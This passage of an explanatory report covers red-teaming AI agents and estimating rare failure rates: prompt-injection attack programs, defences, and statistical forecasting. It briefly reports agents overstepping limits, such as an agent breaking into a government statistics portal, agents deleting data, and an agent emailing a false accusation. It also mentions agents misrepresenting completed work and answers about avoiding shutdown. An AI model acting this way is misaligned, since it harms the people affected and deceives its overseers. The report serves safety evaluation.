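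A fixed number of queries is a hard test for people, who may need few queries but a lot of time to think, while a program can send thousands. Wei and colleagues also gave their program six categories of failure and some starting examples. It found 12 new patterns of attack, but it could not report a failure outside those six categories. The same is true of any program that recognises failures by fixed rules. If the rules describe stolen data and unauthorised payments, the program would probably miss an agent that had mistaken itself for its twin.

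Red-teaming programs can also come to rely on a few kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI's automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, settled on a small class of strategies when it trained against a single opponent. Google tries to prevent this by rewarding its own red-teamer for new kinds of manipulation rather than new wordings.

Automated tools also become outdated quickly. He et al. tried an earlier program, VeriGrey, on an older Gemini model and found that it succeeded in about 68% of cases in one set of simulated workplaces. On the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, it succeeded in less than 1%, while ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4% of its tests. Anyone who relied on VeriGrey alone would have concluded that the newer model was almost immune. However, part of the gap between the two programs arises because ASPIRE could choose its own goals and tasks, whereas VeriGrey had to use preset ones.

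Mixed teams try to combine these strengths. People can choose which harms to look for, question the design and investigate odd results, while programs try thousands of variations and repeat them after each repair. It's less clear who should do the planning. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements in a controlled network: agents that worked entirely alone, agents that drew up a plan first, and agents that followed an expert's plan. An expert's plan directs effort towards what matters, but it probably also makes the agent less likely to find something the expert never considered.

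### Success rate and coverage

A red team can report its success rate (how often it succeeds) or its coverage (how many different ways it succeeds). A search that improves one can worsen the other.

Damianakis and Psounis measured both success rate and coverage with AutoPI, a program that attacked an agent running on an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, in 949 simulated scenarios. Success rate was the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, and coverage was the number of techniques, from a published classification of 34, that worked at least once. They compared a strategy that kept refining a single attack already suited to the scenarios with one that worked through the whole classification. Both could make up to 529 attempts per scenario. In a similar comparison, He and colleagues switched off parts of ASPIRE.

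| Search | Success rate | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 67.0% of scenarios | 20 of 34 techniques |
| AutoPI, working through the classification | 42.9% of scenarios | 31 of 34 techniques |
| ASPIRE, following up known leads only | 45.5% of tests | 24 vulnerabilities |
| ASPIRE, exploring only | 40.0% of tests | 81 vulnerabilities |
| ASPIRE, both together | 52.4% of tests | 96 vulnerabilities |

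Coverage matters more to someone who wants to list failures. An attacker can choose whichever kind of attack works best, so a system's true robustness is the share of scenarios in which it withstands the best attack of the kind it handles worst. A team that tests only some kinds can't underestimate this share, but may greatly overestimate it. If a system withstands the best attacks of three kinds in 95%, 90% and 40% of scenarios, a team that omits the third kind will report 90% instead of 40%.

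Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the testers restricted the attacker to a single kind of attack. The general attacker had evidently missed some successful attacks of that kind.

Coverage figures have weaknesses too. AutoPI builds its attacks from the same classification used to score its coverage, which gives it an advantage over rival programs. When variety was measured without the classification, AutoPI's attacks were still the most varied in scenarios that resisted the standard attack, but not across all scenarios.

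The figure also depends on what the team counts. ASPIRE reached all 27 places where an outsider could plant text and 60 of the 61 tools that read such text. It found ways to misuse only 52 of the 90 tools that take actions, and 7 of 23 in a simulated shopping service. The tools that take actions matter most to an operator. The 38 it could not misuse may be safe, or may need a longer chain of steps than ASPIRE managed.

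The distinction also affects how operators should judge a defence. He et al. tested three defences against prompt injection: Spotlighting, which marks text from untrusted sources; PI-Guard, which tries to detect planted instructions; and MELON, which checks whether the agent would take an action even without the user's task. Damianakis and Psounis use the results to argue that coverage should be reported.

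| Defence | Success rate in one set of scenarios | Unique vulnerabilities | Working methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.4% | 96 | 6 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 89 (7.3% fewer) | 6 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 84 (12.5% fewer) | 6 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 78 (18.8% fewer) | 6 |

PI-Guard looks best by success rate. MELON looks nearly useless by that measure but removed the most vulnerabilities. None of the three defences eliminated any of the six methods of attack, partly because the methods are broad and each one stays on the list if it works even once. The smallest reduction, from 96 vulnerabilities to 89, could be due to chance, since repeated searches seldom take the same path.

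### How little one run reveals

Erdem measured how much repeated searches differ. He had four models attack the same isolated practice target 100 times each, with the same instructions. The target had three deliberately weak services. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths, a Qwen model took 69 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took 48. Claude Sonnet 4 took 28, but a setup mistake gave it a different temperature, so its figure isn't comparable.

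Most earlier studies of this kind made between one and ten runs per model. A single run of GPT-4o-mini would have shown only one of at least 98 paths, and could easily have missed important behaviour. In 49% of its runs, the model found a password on one service and tried it on another, although its instructions didn't mention doing so. One run has a 51% chance of missing this, and five runs have about a 3% chance.

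These 98 paths all led towards the same three weak services, so they were not 98 different failures. Gemini, which took fewer paths, broke into all three services more often (85 runs against 56). The models are old, and Erdem's software nudged them to continue whenever they stalled, which affected the paths they took. The numbers won't apply to a current agent, but a team that tests any agent once per scenario is taking a very small sample.

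### When the search finds nothing

A red team can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but can't prove that no failures remain. In Shapira and colleagues' study, several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. If the study had ended a little earlier, impersonation might have appeared among the attacks the agents could resist. Damianakis and Psounis cite a larger example, in which researchers retested twelve defences, most of which had originally kept attackers' success rate close to zero. Once the attackers adapted to the defences, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time.

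One confirmed failure is enough to justify a repair, and an unsuccessful search still provides some evidence if the team reports who searched, for what and with how many attempts. ASPIRE's final map helps by separating routes that the program tried without success from routes it never tried, and He and colleagues don't count either as proof of security. Statistical methods can sometimes bound what a search has missed. All of this assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, but some models don't.

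*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for research into fast, broad screening for unknown risks before a model's release. It discusses this need in relation to harm to users' mental health, but the need applies at least as much to infrastructure, where red teams usually begin with a list of harms and may never look beyond it.

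### Tests and ordinary use

Testers choose attempts that might cause failures, so their success rates don't predict how often failures will occur in service. ASPIRE's 52.4% doesn't mean that half of an agent's ordinary tasks will go wrong. Damianakis and Psounis say their figures don't estimate real-world risk, because they gave their attacker more information and more attempts than a real one would normally have.

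This matters much more for accidents than for determined attackers, who also pick whatever is most likely to work. Nobody attacked AWS Cost Explorer, and the agent that deleted Alexey Grigorev's course data was trying to remove duplicates. A red team that only imitates attackers would miss failures like these. Majumdar and colleagues propose a broader kind of red-teaming, in which teams ask what they did, or failed to do, that could cause a failure in real conditions. For the cloud-repair agent, that would mean testing ordinary situations, such as a vague instruction, a mislabelled server or an alarm during a rollback.

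### Live infrastructure and multiple agents

Red teams often can't test live infrastructure safely, because a successful test could do real damage, such as making an agent delete a hospital's database. Testing a copy avoids this, but the copy may lack the real system's heavy traffic, forgotten passwords and unwritten rules, which often contribute to unanticipated failures. Teams can make the copy more realistic by using the real system's settings and replaying old incidents. They can also let an agent watch the live system and propose actions that nobody carries out, although this won't show how the system would have responded to them.

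Even a test copy of a system needs firm boundaries, because agents running in it can affect people and systems outside. Shapira and colleagues isolated their agents' machines but left them connected to email and to a public social network for agents. One agent published an account of how it had destroyed its email setup, and an agent outside the laboratory then put it on a list of "arrests". In a later test, an agent sent a false accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal was also doing internal research, not working for a customer.

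Copying a system is harder still when it contains several agents, because testers have to reproduce how the agents influence one another. This influence can be good or bad. In Shapira and colleagues' study, one agent passed an outsider's rules to another without anyone asking it to, but a different pair discussed a researcher's suspicious requests and agreed to be more careful. Neither exchange could have occurred if each agent had been tested alone.

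Bengio and colleagues list red-teaming of several agents working together as a research priority, and say practice for such systems is less mature than for some other parts of managing agents. An operator whose agents exchange messages with a supplier's agents would also need the supplier to take part in the test, or have to guess how the supplier's agents behave.

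## Estimating how often a known kind of failure will occur

A failure with a one in a million chance of occurring in any given task has about a 99.3% chance of occurring at least once in five million independent tasks. The chance that it occurs in none of them is 0.999999^5,000,000, or about 0.7%. A service that runs a million agent tasks a month would run five million in five months.

An operator who has identified a failure mode also needs to know how often it occurs, but ordinary testing is very slow at measuring low rates. Researchers have developed several faster methods since 2025. On short pieces of text, their estimates are often within a factor of ten of the true rate, but there is very little evidence of how well the methods work for agents.

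### What a clean test shows

Suppose an agent completes n independent test tasks without deleting a wrong resource. If its probability of failure on each task is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher p would make a run without failures even less likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

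After 3,000 tasks without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million tasks without a failure. A single failure in n tasks raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

A test that finds no failures can be too small to show whether a fix worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a model to write safer code and looked for one security flaw, a way of comparing secret tokens that can leak information through its timing. They would typically find no flaws in 2,000 samples from the model before this training and 2,000 after it. Both rates would then probably be below 0.15%, but the test would not show whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand samples to show that the flaw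 had become rarer.

The tests also have to be independent. An operator who runs 30 old tickets 100 times each has 3,000 results, but they provide little information about tickets unlike those 30.

Measuring a rate takes far more tests than bounding it. If a failure has probability p and is measured directly with n tests, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100/p tests. A failure with a probability of one in 100,000 would therefore require ten million tests, which *SCARCE* (2026) calls entirely infeasible for conversations of several turns. If each test of an agent took one minute, ten million would take 19 years of running time. A one-in-a-billion failure would require 100 billion tests, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

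### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Most tests record only whether each answer failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one randomly sampled answer to the query shows a given behaviour. If a ticket leads an agent to delete the wrong server in three of 1,000 repeated runs, the ticket's elicitation probability for that behaviour is about 0.3%.

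For a deployment of n queries, they use these probabilities to define three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one failure if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i and ∏ means multiplying over all the queries.

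Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of eliciting the failure, the worst-query risk is 0.01%, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query elicits it, is 63%.

A large deployment will probably include riskier queries than any in a small test. To forecast how much riskier, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries. Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, the top scores should rise by roughly the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The researchers therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend it to the size of the deployment.

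The table gives an invented example in which the operator tests 1,000 queries and the line rises by 0.4 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The last column gives each score s converted back into a probability, exp(−exp(−s)).

| Number of queries | Top score on the line | Worst-query risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −2.6 | 0.00014% |
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.2 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.8 | 0.24% |
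| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.4 | 1.7% |

In the test, even the riskiest query would fail only about once in 8,000 attempts, so the operator would probably see no failures. The forecast is that a deployment 100 times larger will contain a query that fails about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this method mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The queries asked for harmful information that the models should refuse to give. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their forecasts with those from a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

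The average log error (base 10) was 1.7 for the straight-line method, a factor of about 50, and 2.4 for the log-normal method, a factor of about 250. Still, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual risk. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An operator can't tell beforehand whether a forecast is close or far off. Most of the risks were tiny, though, and the average gap between forecast and actual risk was less than two percentage points.

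The straight-line method was less likely to make a model look safer than it is. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. It also forecast aggregate risk more accurately, with an average log error of 1.3 against 2.5 when starting from 1,000 queries.

In an experiment closer to the behaviour of agents, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the standing instructions that set its role. The forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. But the model was only answering questions, and it might act differently with real tools.

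The method would also be harder to use on an agent. For most of their forecasts, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. An operator can't calculate the probability of "deletes the wrong server" that way, and would have to run each ticket many times. With 100 runs per ticket, the lowest nonzero rate the operator can measure is 1%. A ticket that never fails has a score of minus infinity, so the operator can't fit the line until at least ten tickets have failed at least once. When the researchers had this problem in a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, they increased the number of samples per query from 100 to 500.

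The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Because the line depends on only ten scores, a different random set of test queries could also give a noticeably different forecast.

### Importance sampling

Another way to measure a rare failure is to make it common and then correct for having done so. Testers alter the model so that it fails more often, sample from the altered version, and give each failure a weight equal to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This is importance sampling, which engineers and financial analysts used long before language models existed. The formula is:

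estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are outputs sampled from the altered model, p(yᵢ) is the probability that the original model would produce yᵢ, and q(yᵢ) is the probability that the altered one would. The term h(yᵢ) is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, as long as the altered model can produce every failure the original can.

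Suppose a model issues a certain harmful command once in 10,000 answers, and an altered version issues it in 20% of answers. Each failure of the altered version has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 samples from the altered version, testers see about 100 failures and calculate 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. The relative standard error is about 9%. Sampling the original model directly would take about 1.25 million answers to be as precise, and 500 direct samples would probably contain no failures.

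This example is unrealistically easy because the failure takes only one form. Suppose the model can issue either of two harmful commands, each once in 20,000 answers, and the alteration makes the first common but leaves the second as rare as before. In about 97.5% of tests, the 500 samples will include only the first command, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the other 2.5%, the second command will appear with a weight of 1, and the estimate will be about 20 times the true rate. The estimates still average to the true rate over many tests, although almost every individual estimate is wrong.

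Long outputs make the weights unstable. A model writes one token at a time, so the weight of an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original and altered models' probabilities differ by 1% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and an agent's run can easily be longer than that.

### Four methods published in 2026

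In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) created the altered model by adding a fixed adjustment to the original's internal activity, which made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Such estimates are necessary because testing each question once can miss rare failures. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked each of 313 harmful questions once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Importance sampling matched the rates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

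The reference figures are rough, because 10,000 samples contain only about ten failures if the rate is one in 1,000. With ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The results therefore provide little evidence about much rarer failures.

Yang and colleagues tested rarer events. They trained the altered model to make the event more likely, with a penalty that kept its writing close to the original's. To check their estimates, they chose events whose true rates they could calculate, such as whether the word "Sorceress" appears in a continuation of "Once upon a time". The model's probabilities for each next token show how likely the word is even when it never appears, so they could verify rates down to about one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method needed on average over 800 times less computing than direct sampling,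 including the computing used for training.

The training reduces total computing only when the event is rare. For a sequence of three common words with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 60 times as much computing as direct sampling. The reduction was also smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, it was elevenfold at best. An agent's failures will usually be more complicated still, since a wrong deletion can follow from many different sequences of tool calls.

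Reichherzer and colleagues get their altered model from the safety training itself. They compare a model's token probabilities before and after training, then push the model in the direction opposite to training until the failure is common. From the failures they sample there, they calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength of the push, and extrapolate back to the trained model. In their main example, 124 of 1,024 samples failed at the chosen strength, 5.5 steps away from the trained model. Over that distance, an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7. Even so, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts.

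Reweighting the same failures by importance sampling showed how the problem of multiple forms arises in practice. In one coding task, the altered model produced none of the failing programs that the trained model wrote. The reweighted estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while extrapolation came within about a third of it. When the altered model produced nearly all the real forms, reweighting was usually more accurate than extrapolation. A developer can calculate both estimates from one set of samples, and a wide difference between them is a reason for suspicion.

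These three methods need access to a model's internals or its full token probabilities, but the fourth needs only to send prompts and read replies. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the rate of a rare failure in stages. To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 produces extremely long replies, they generated 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest replies, which were over 492 tokens. They then varied those prompts, keeping only variations whose replies were also over 492 tokens, and again selected the longest tenth. Repeating this process raised the threshold to 1,022 and then 2,243 tokens, and about 23% of the last group reached the target of 6,000. The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about one in 4,300, from 3,700 samples.

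Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 samples, but those were for behaviours that occurred in at least 10% of prompts, which is common enough to measure directly. The prompts were strings of tokens generated by a mathematical procedure, not real requests. Generating them from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and the researchers say the figures don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

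Working in stages also requires a way to measure partial failure. This is possible for failures defined by reply length, but may not be for deleting a production database, because a run can look entirely normal until the last command.

| Method | Access it needs | Sampling or computing | How the researchers checked it | What they tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | 10,000 direct samples per query | Single answers to questions |
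| Yang and colleagues | Model weights | Over 800 times less computing, for the rarest events | Rates calculated from token probabilities | Chosen words in up to 50 tokens of text |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities of two versions of a model | About 1,000 judged samples instead of up to hundreds of thousands | Direct counts for 41 rates | Short pieces of code |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and replies only | 200 to 3,700 samples per estimate | Direct sampling in four set-ups | Overlong or repetitive replies |

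None of these results concerns an agent using tools. The code samples are the closest to infrastructure work, since agents also write patches, but the model only had to complete a short expression or function. An operator that rents a model through a provider's interface could use only the last method, so the provider would have to run the others or grant much deeper access than usual.

Comparing such methods fairly is also difficult. Squared relative error, a common measure, gives an estimate of zero a penalty of only 1, but an estimate ten times too high a penalty of 81. It can therefore favour a method that misses failures altogether. Yang and colleagues instead measure how many orders of magnitude an estimate is out by, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules for the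 same purpose, covering probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The choice of test events also affects the comparison. Yang and colleagues found that the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) worked well for moderately common events but recorded no hits for events rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

Angell, Yang, Reichherzer and their colleagues estimate how often a fixed query leads to a failure by chance alone, but an operator needs the failure rate across the whole mix of queries the system will receive.

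Suppose an agent deletes the wrong resource once in 100,000 routine tickets but once in 1,000 tickets during an outage. If outages produce 1% of tickets, the overall rate is about two in 100,000. If they produce 20% in a bad month, the rate rises to about 21 in 100,000, although the agent hasn't changed. A test on tickets from quiet months would miss this increase.

Small differences in wording can matter as much as the type of task. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times, without changing its meaning or trying to trick the model being tested. For one question, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about five in a trillion to 0.15%. A precise estimate for a single query is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will fail in service.

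*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to the queries. The method learns which inputs cause the most failures, tests those more heavily and reweights the results. It measured error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. The inputs were maths questions built from templates, so the researchers could define the whole range of possible questions, which nobody can do for the tickets a cloud platform will receive next year.

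Using real past queries avoids having to define the range of queries to test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. An automated judge then counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers apply the same judge to its real conversations and compare the rates. This tests the predictions directly, which is rare in this field.

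The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On average, it was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Many rates had hardly changed, and that assumption is hard to beat for those. The simulation was more useful where rates had changed, which is where an operator most needs a warning.

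The worst forecast, which is especially relevant to agents, concerned the tendency of some of these models to use web search as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause was that the simulated environment didn't reproduce the real tools closely enough. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for any misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues report promising results from better simulation of tools, including for agents used inside OpenAI, but their main forecasts cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations and exclude OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

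*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. An outside auditor could therefore use this method to get useful estimates for a chatbot, but not for an agent that runs a network.

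An operator could replay its old tickets through a new agent in much the same way. But an agent's first action changes what its next query returns, whereas a chatbot's reply leaves the rest of the world unchanged. If the engineer restarted server A and the agent chooses to restart server B, the old logs don't show what would have happened next. Somebody has to build a simulation to predict that, and errors in the simulation will affect the estimated rate.

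### Recognising the failure

All these methods estimate how often an already named behaviour occurs, so kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet need separate treatment. The methods also need a judge (a person, a program or another model) to decide whether each output is a failure.

When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, and the judge wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless runs. In a million runs, there will be about ten real failures and 1,000 false alarms, so the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high. Missing half the failures would only halve the estimate. But people can remove the false alarms by checking the 1,000 or so flagged runs, whereas to find five missed failures they would have to search nearly a million unflagged runs.

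The best-validated studies avoided this problem by choosing failures that a simple program can recognise. Yang and colleagues searched for exact words, Eshra and colleagues measured length and repetition, and Reichherzer and colleagues checked code with a parser or by running it. Angell and colleagues had to use language models to recognise harmful answers, and they say that these models can make mistakes.

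Some infrastructure failures are easy to check. A program can test whether a database still exists, or whether the agent changed anything outside its permitted list. It is much harder to judge whether a plausible diagnosis was wrong, so operators are likely to have better estimates of how often agents delete things they shouldn't than of how often they give bad advice.

### Long agent runs

A single answer has one obvious point at which to judge it, but an agent's run may take minutes or hours and involve dozens of tool calls, and a failure can begin long before anyone would notice it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that half of the faults it examined entered in roughly the first 18% of a run. In 37 of 88 failed runs from one public collection, the fault entered before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive. Operators who count failures by the step where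 they became visible could therefore measure how often a later symptom occurs instead of the fault that caused it.

The same study found that in 45% of the hand-built failures in that collection, a provider's content filter crashed the run and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A judge that reads only the final answer would count these as the agent's mistakes. The measured failure rate would then change whenever the provider adjusted its filter, even if the agent's decisions stayed the same.

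Angell and colleagues outline how to extend importance sampling to conversations with several turns, by multiplying the weights for each turn and simulating the user's replies. They did not test this extension. For an agent, the simulation would have to produce tool results instead. If the original and altered models use the same simulation, the probabilities of those results cancel out of the weight, but the weights for the agent's own tokens still multiply. Yang and colleagues motivate their method with an agent that deletes a production database, but their longest tests were 50 tokens.

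Until somebody validates these methods on agents, operators can sometimes get a usable estimate by splitting a failure into stages, much as Eshra and colleagues do. Suppose one server in 1,000 has the wrong label in the inventory, and an agent asked to clean up a mislabelled server deletes it one time in 50. If the agent receives clean-up requests for all servers equally often, about one request in 50,000 will end in a wrong deletion of this kind. Measuring that rate directly to within 10% would take about five million runs. The operator could instead audit the labels to estimate how many are wrong, then estimate how often the agent deletes a mislabelled server by running it about 5,000 times in a copy of the system where the label is already wrong.

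The result covers only deletions caused by a wrong label. Deletions with other causes, such as a vague instruction or a stray key, need their own estimates, which the operator has to add to this one to get the total. Hazard analysis can supply the list of causes, but the total will leave out deletions from any cause missing from that list, however common they are.

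## Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen

Analysts can sometimes estimate how often unseen failures will occur and the minimum number of kinds they belong to, even though they cannot list them. Ecologists face the same problem when they sort a sample of rainforest insects into species and ask how much they have missed. Their best clue is the number of species they caught only once. If half the species in a large sample appeared only once, there are surely more to find, but a new one would be a surprise if every species had appeared dozens of times.

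### The chance that the next session is something new

The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is called the unseen mass. The Good-Turing estimate of it is f1/n, where n is the number of observations and f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

It works because an observation's kind is missing from the rest of the sample exactly when that kind occurred only once. The share of the n observations that would have been new, given all the others, is therefore f1/n.

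Suppose an operator samples 2,000 agent sessions from normal service and assigns each one to a single kind of behaviour, such as "restarted the right server" or "closed the ticket without checking the repair". The operator finds 60 kinds, of which 14 occurred once and seven twice. The estimated unseen mass is 14/2,000, or 0.7%. If the service runs a million sessions a month, about 7,000 would show a kind of behaviour that isn't among the 60.

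Under the rule of three, any one kind absent from the sample would probably have a rate below 0.15%, but the rule can't give the combined rate of all the absent kinds. If the operator counted only failures, f1/n would estimate the chance that the next failure is of a new kind.

Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the typical error of the estimate. With f2 as the number of kinds that occurred exactly twice, the mean squared error is approximately

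[2·f2/n + (f1/n)(1 − f1/n)] / n

For the 2,000 sessions, the typical error is 0.26 percentage points, which is quite good for an estimate of 0.7%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound by McAllester and Ortiz that holds however common or rare the kinds are, but its guarantee is much weaker. For 2,000 sessions, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 11 percentage points of the truth, so the unseen mass could be as high as 12%. Narrowing that margin to one point would take about 257,000 sessions.

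### The number of missing kinds

The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, is a lower estimate of the total number of kinds:

S + f1²/(2·f2)

S is the number of kinds observed, and f1 and f2 are again the numbers of kinds that occurred once and twice. In the example, the estimated total is 60 + 14²/(2 × 7) = 74, so at least about 14 kinds remain unseen.

To simplify, suppose there are 38 rare kinds of failure, each occurring on average once in 2,000 sessions. By chance, about 14 will occur once, seven will occur twice, three will occur more often and 14 won't occur at all. The first two numbers match the sample, so 14 is a reasonable guess for the number of kinds the sample missed.

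If the rare kinds are not equally common, the true number is higher, but we can't tell from the sample how much higher. For example, there might be another 100,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion sessions. Together they would add only 0.01 percentage points to the unseen mass, and 2,000 sessions would probably include none of them. This is why Chao1 gives only a minimum, and estimating a maximum requires further assumptions.

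Both formulas use only counts, so they don't measure harm. The 14 missing kinds could all be trivial, such as reading the same log twice, or one of them could be deleting a customer's backups. If that happened once in every 2,000 sessions, it would happen about 500 times a month in a service with a million monthly sessions.

There is some evidence that rare kinds of failure are not usually minor. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) had panels of up to 32 AI judges converse with chat systems and record problems. About 53% of the problems were high-impact regardless of panel size, so the rarer problems that only larger panels found were apparently no milder than the common ones.

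Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose weighting each under-represented condition by how much harm an error in it would cause. This works for conditions that somebody can describe but has seen too rarely. It doesn't work for kinds of failure nobody has thought of, because nobody can assign them a weight.

### From insects to software bugs

Marcel Böhme brought these methods into software testing with *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as the discovery of species. The tester is a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the software or the memory error it causes.

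The Good-Turing estimate gave security researchers their first principled way to express what they had learned from running a fuzzer for a week and finding nothing. It also lets them set a stopping rule, such as continuing until the chance that the next input reveals something new falls below one in 100 million.

The statistics assume random sampling, but good fuzzers build on inputs that have already triggered new program behaviour. Böhme tested whether this bias makes the estimates inaccurate by running AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. However, fuzzers run millions of quick tests, whereas an agent's session may take minutes.

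A fuzzer's estimate gives the chance that the next machine-generated input will find something new, so it depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs. Customers may encounter a bug daily even if machines rarely trigger it. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the same formula to people. If n is the number of times users have run into defects during a trial, f1/n estimates the chance that a defect a new user encounters will be one nobody has reported.

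### An upper bound that holds only on average

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call f1/n a conservative upper bound. They treat every defect reported once as if it came from an endless supply of one-off defects. They argue that the estimate can err only by being too high, because some of these are ordinary defects that happened to occur once.

This is true of the average over many samples, but a developer has only one sample. In their own simulation, a program had 20 bugs that users were equally likely to meet:

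| Encounters in the sample | Average estimate | Average true unseen mass | Samples where the estimate was at least the true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 29.28% | 27.66% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.09% | 7.65% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

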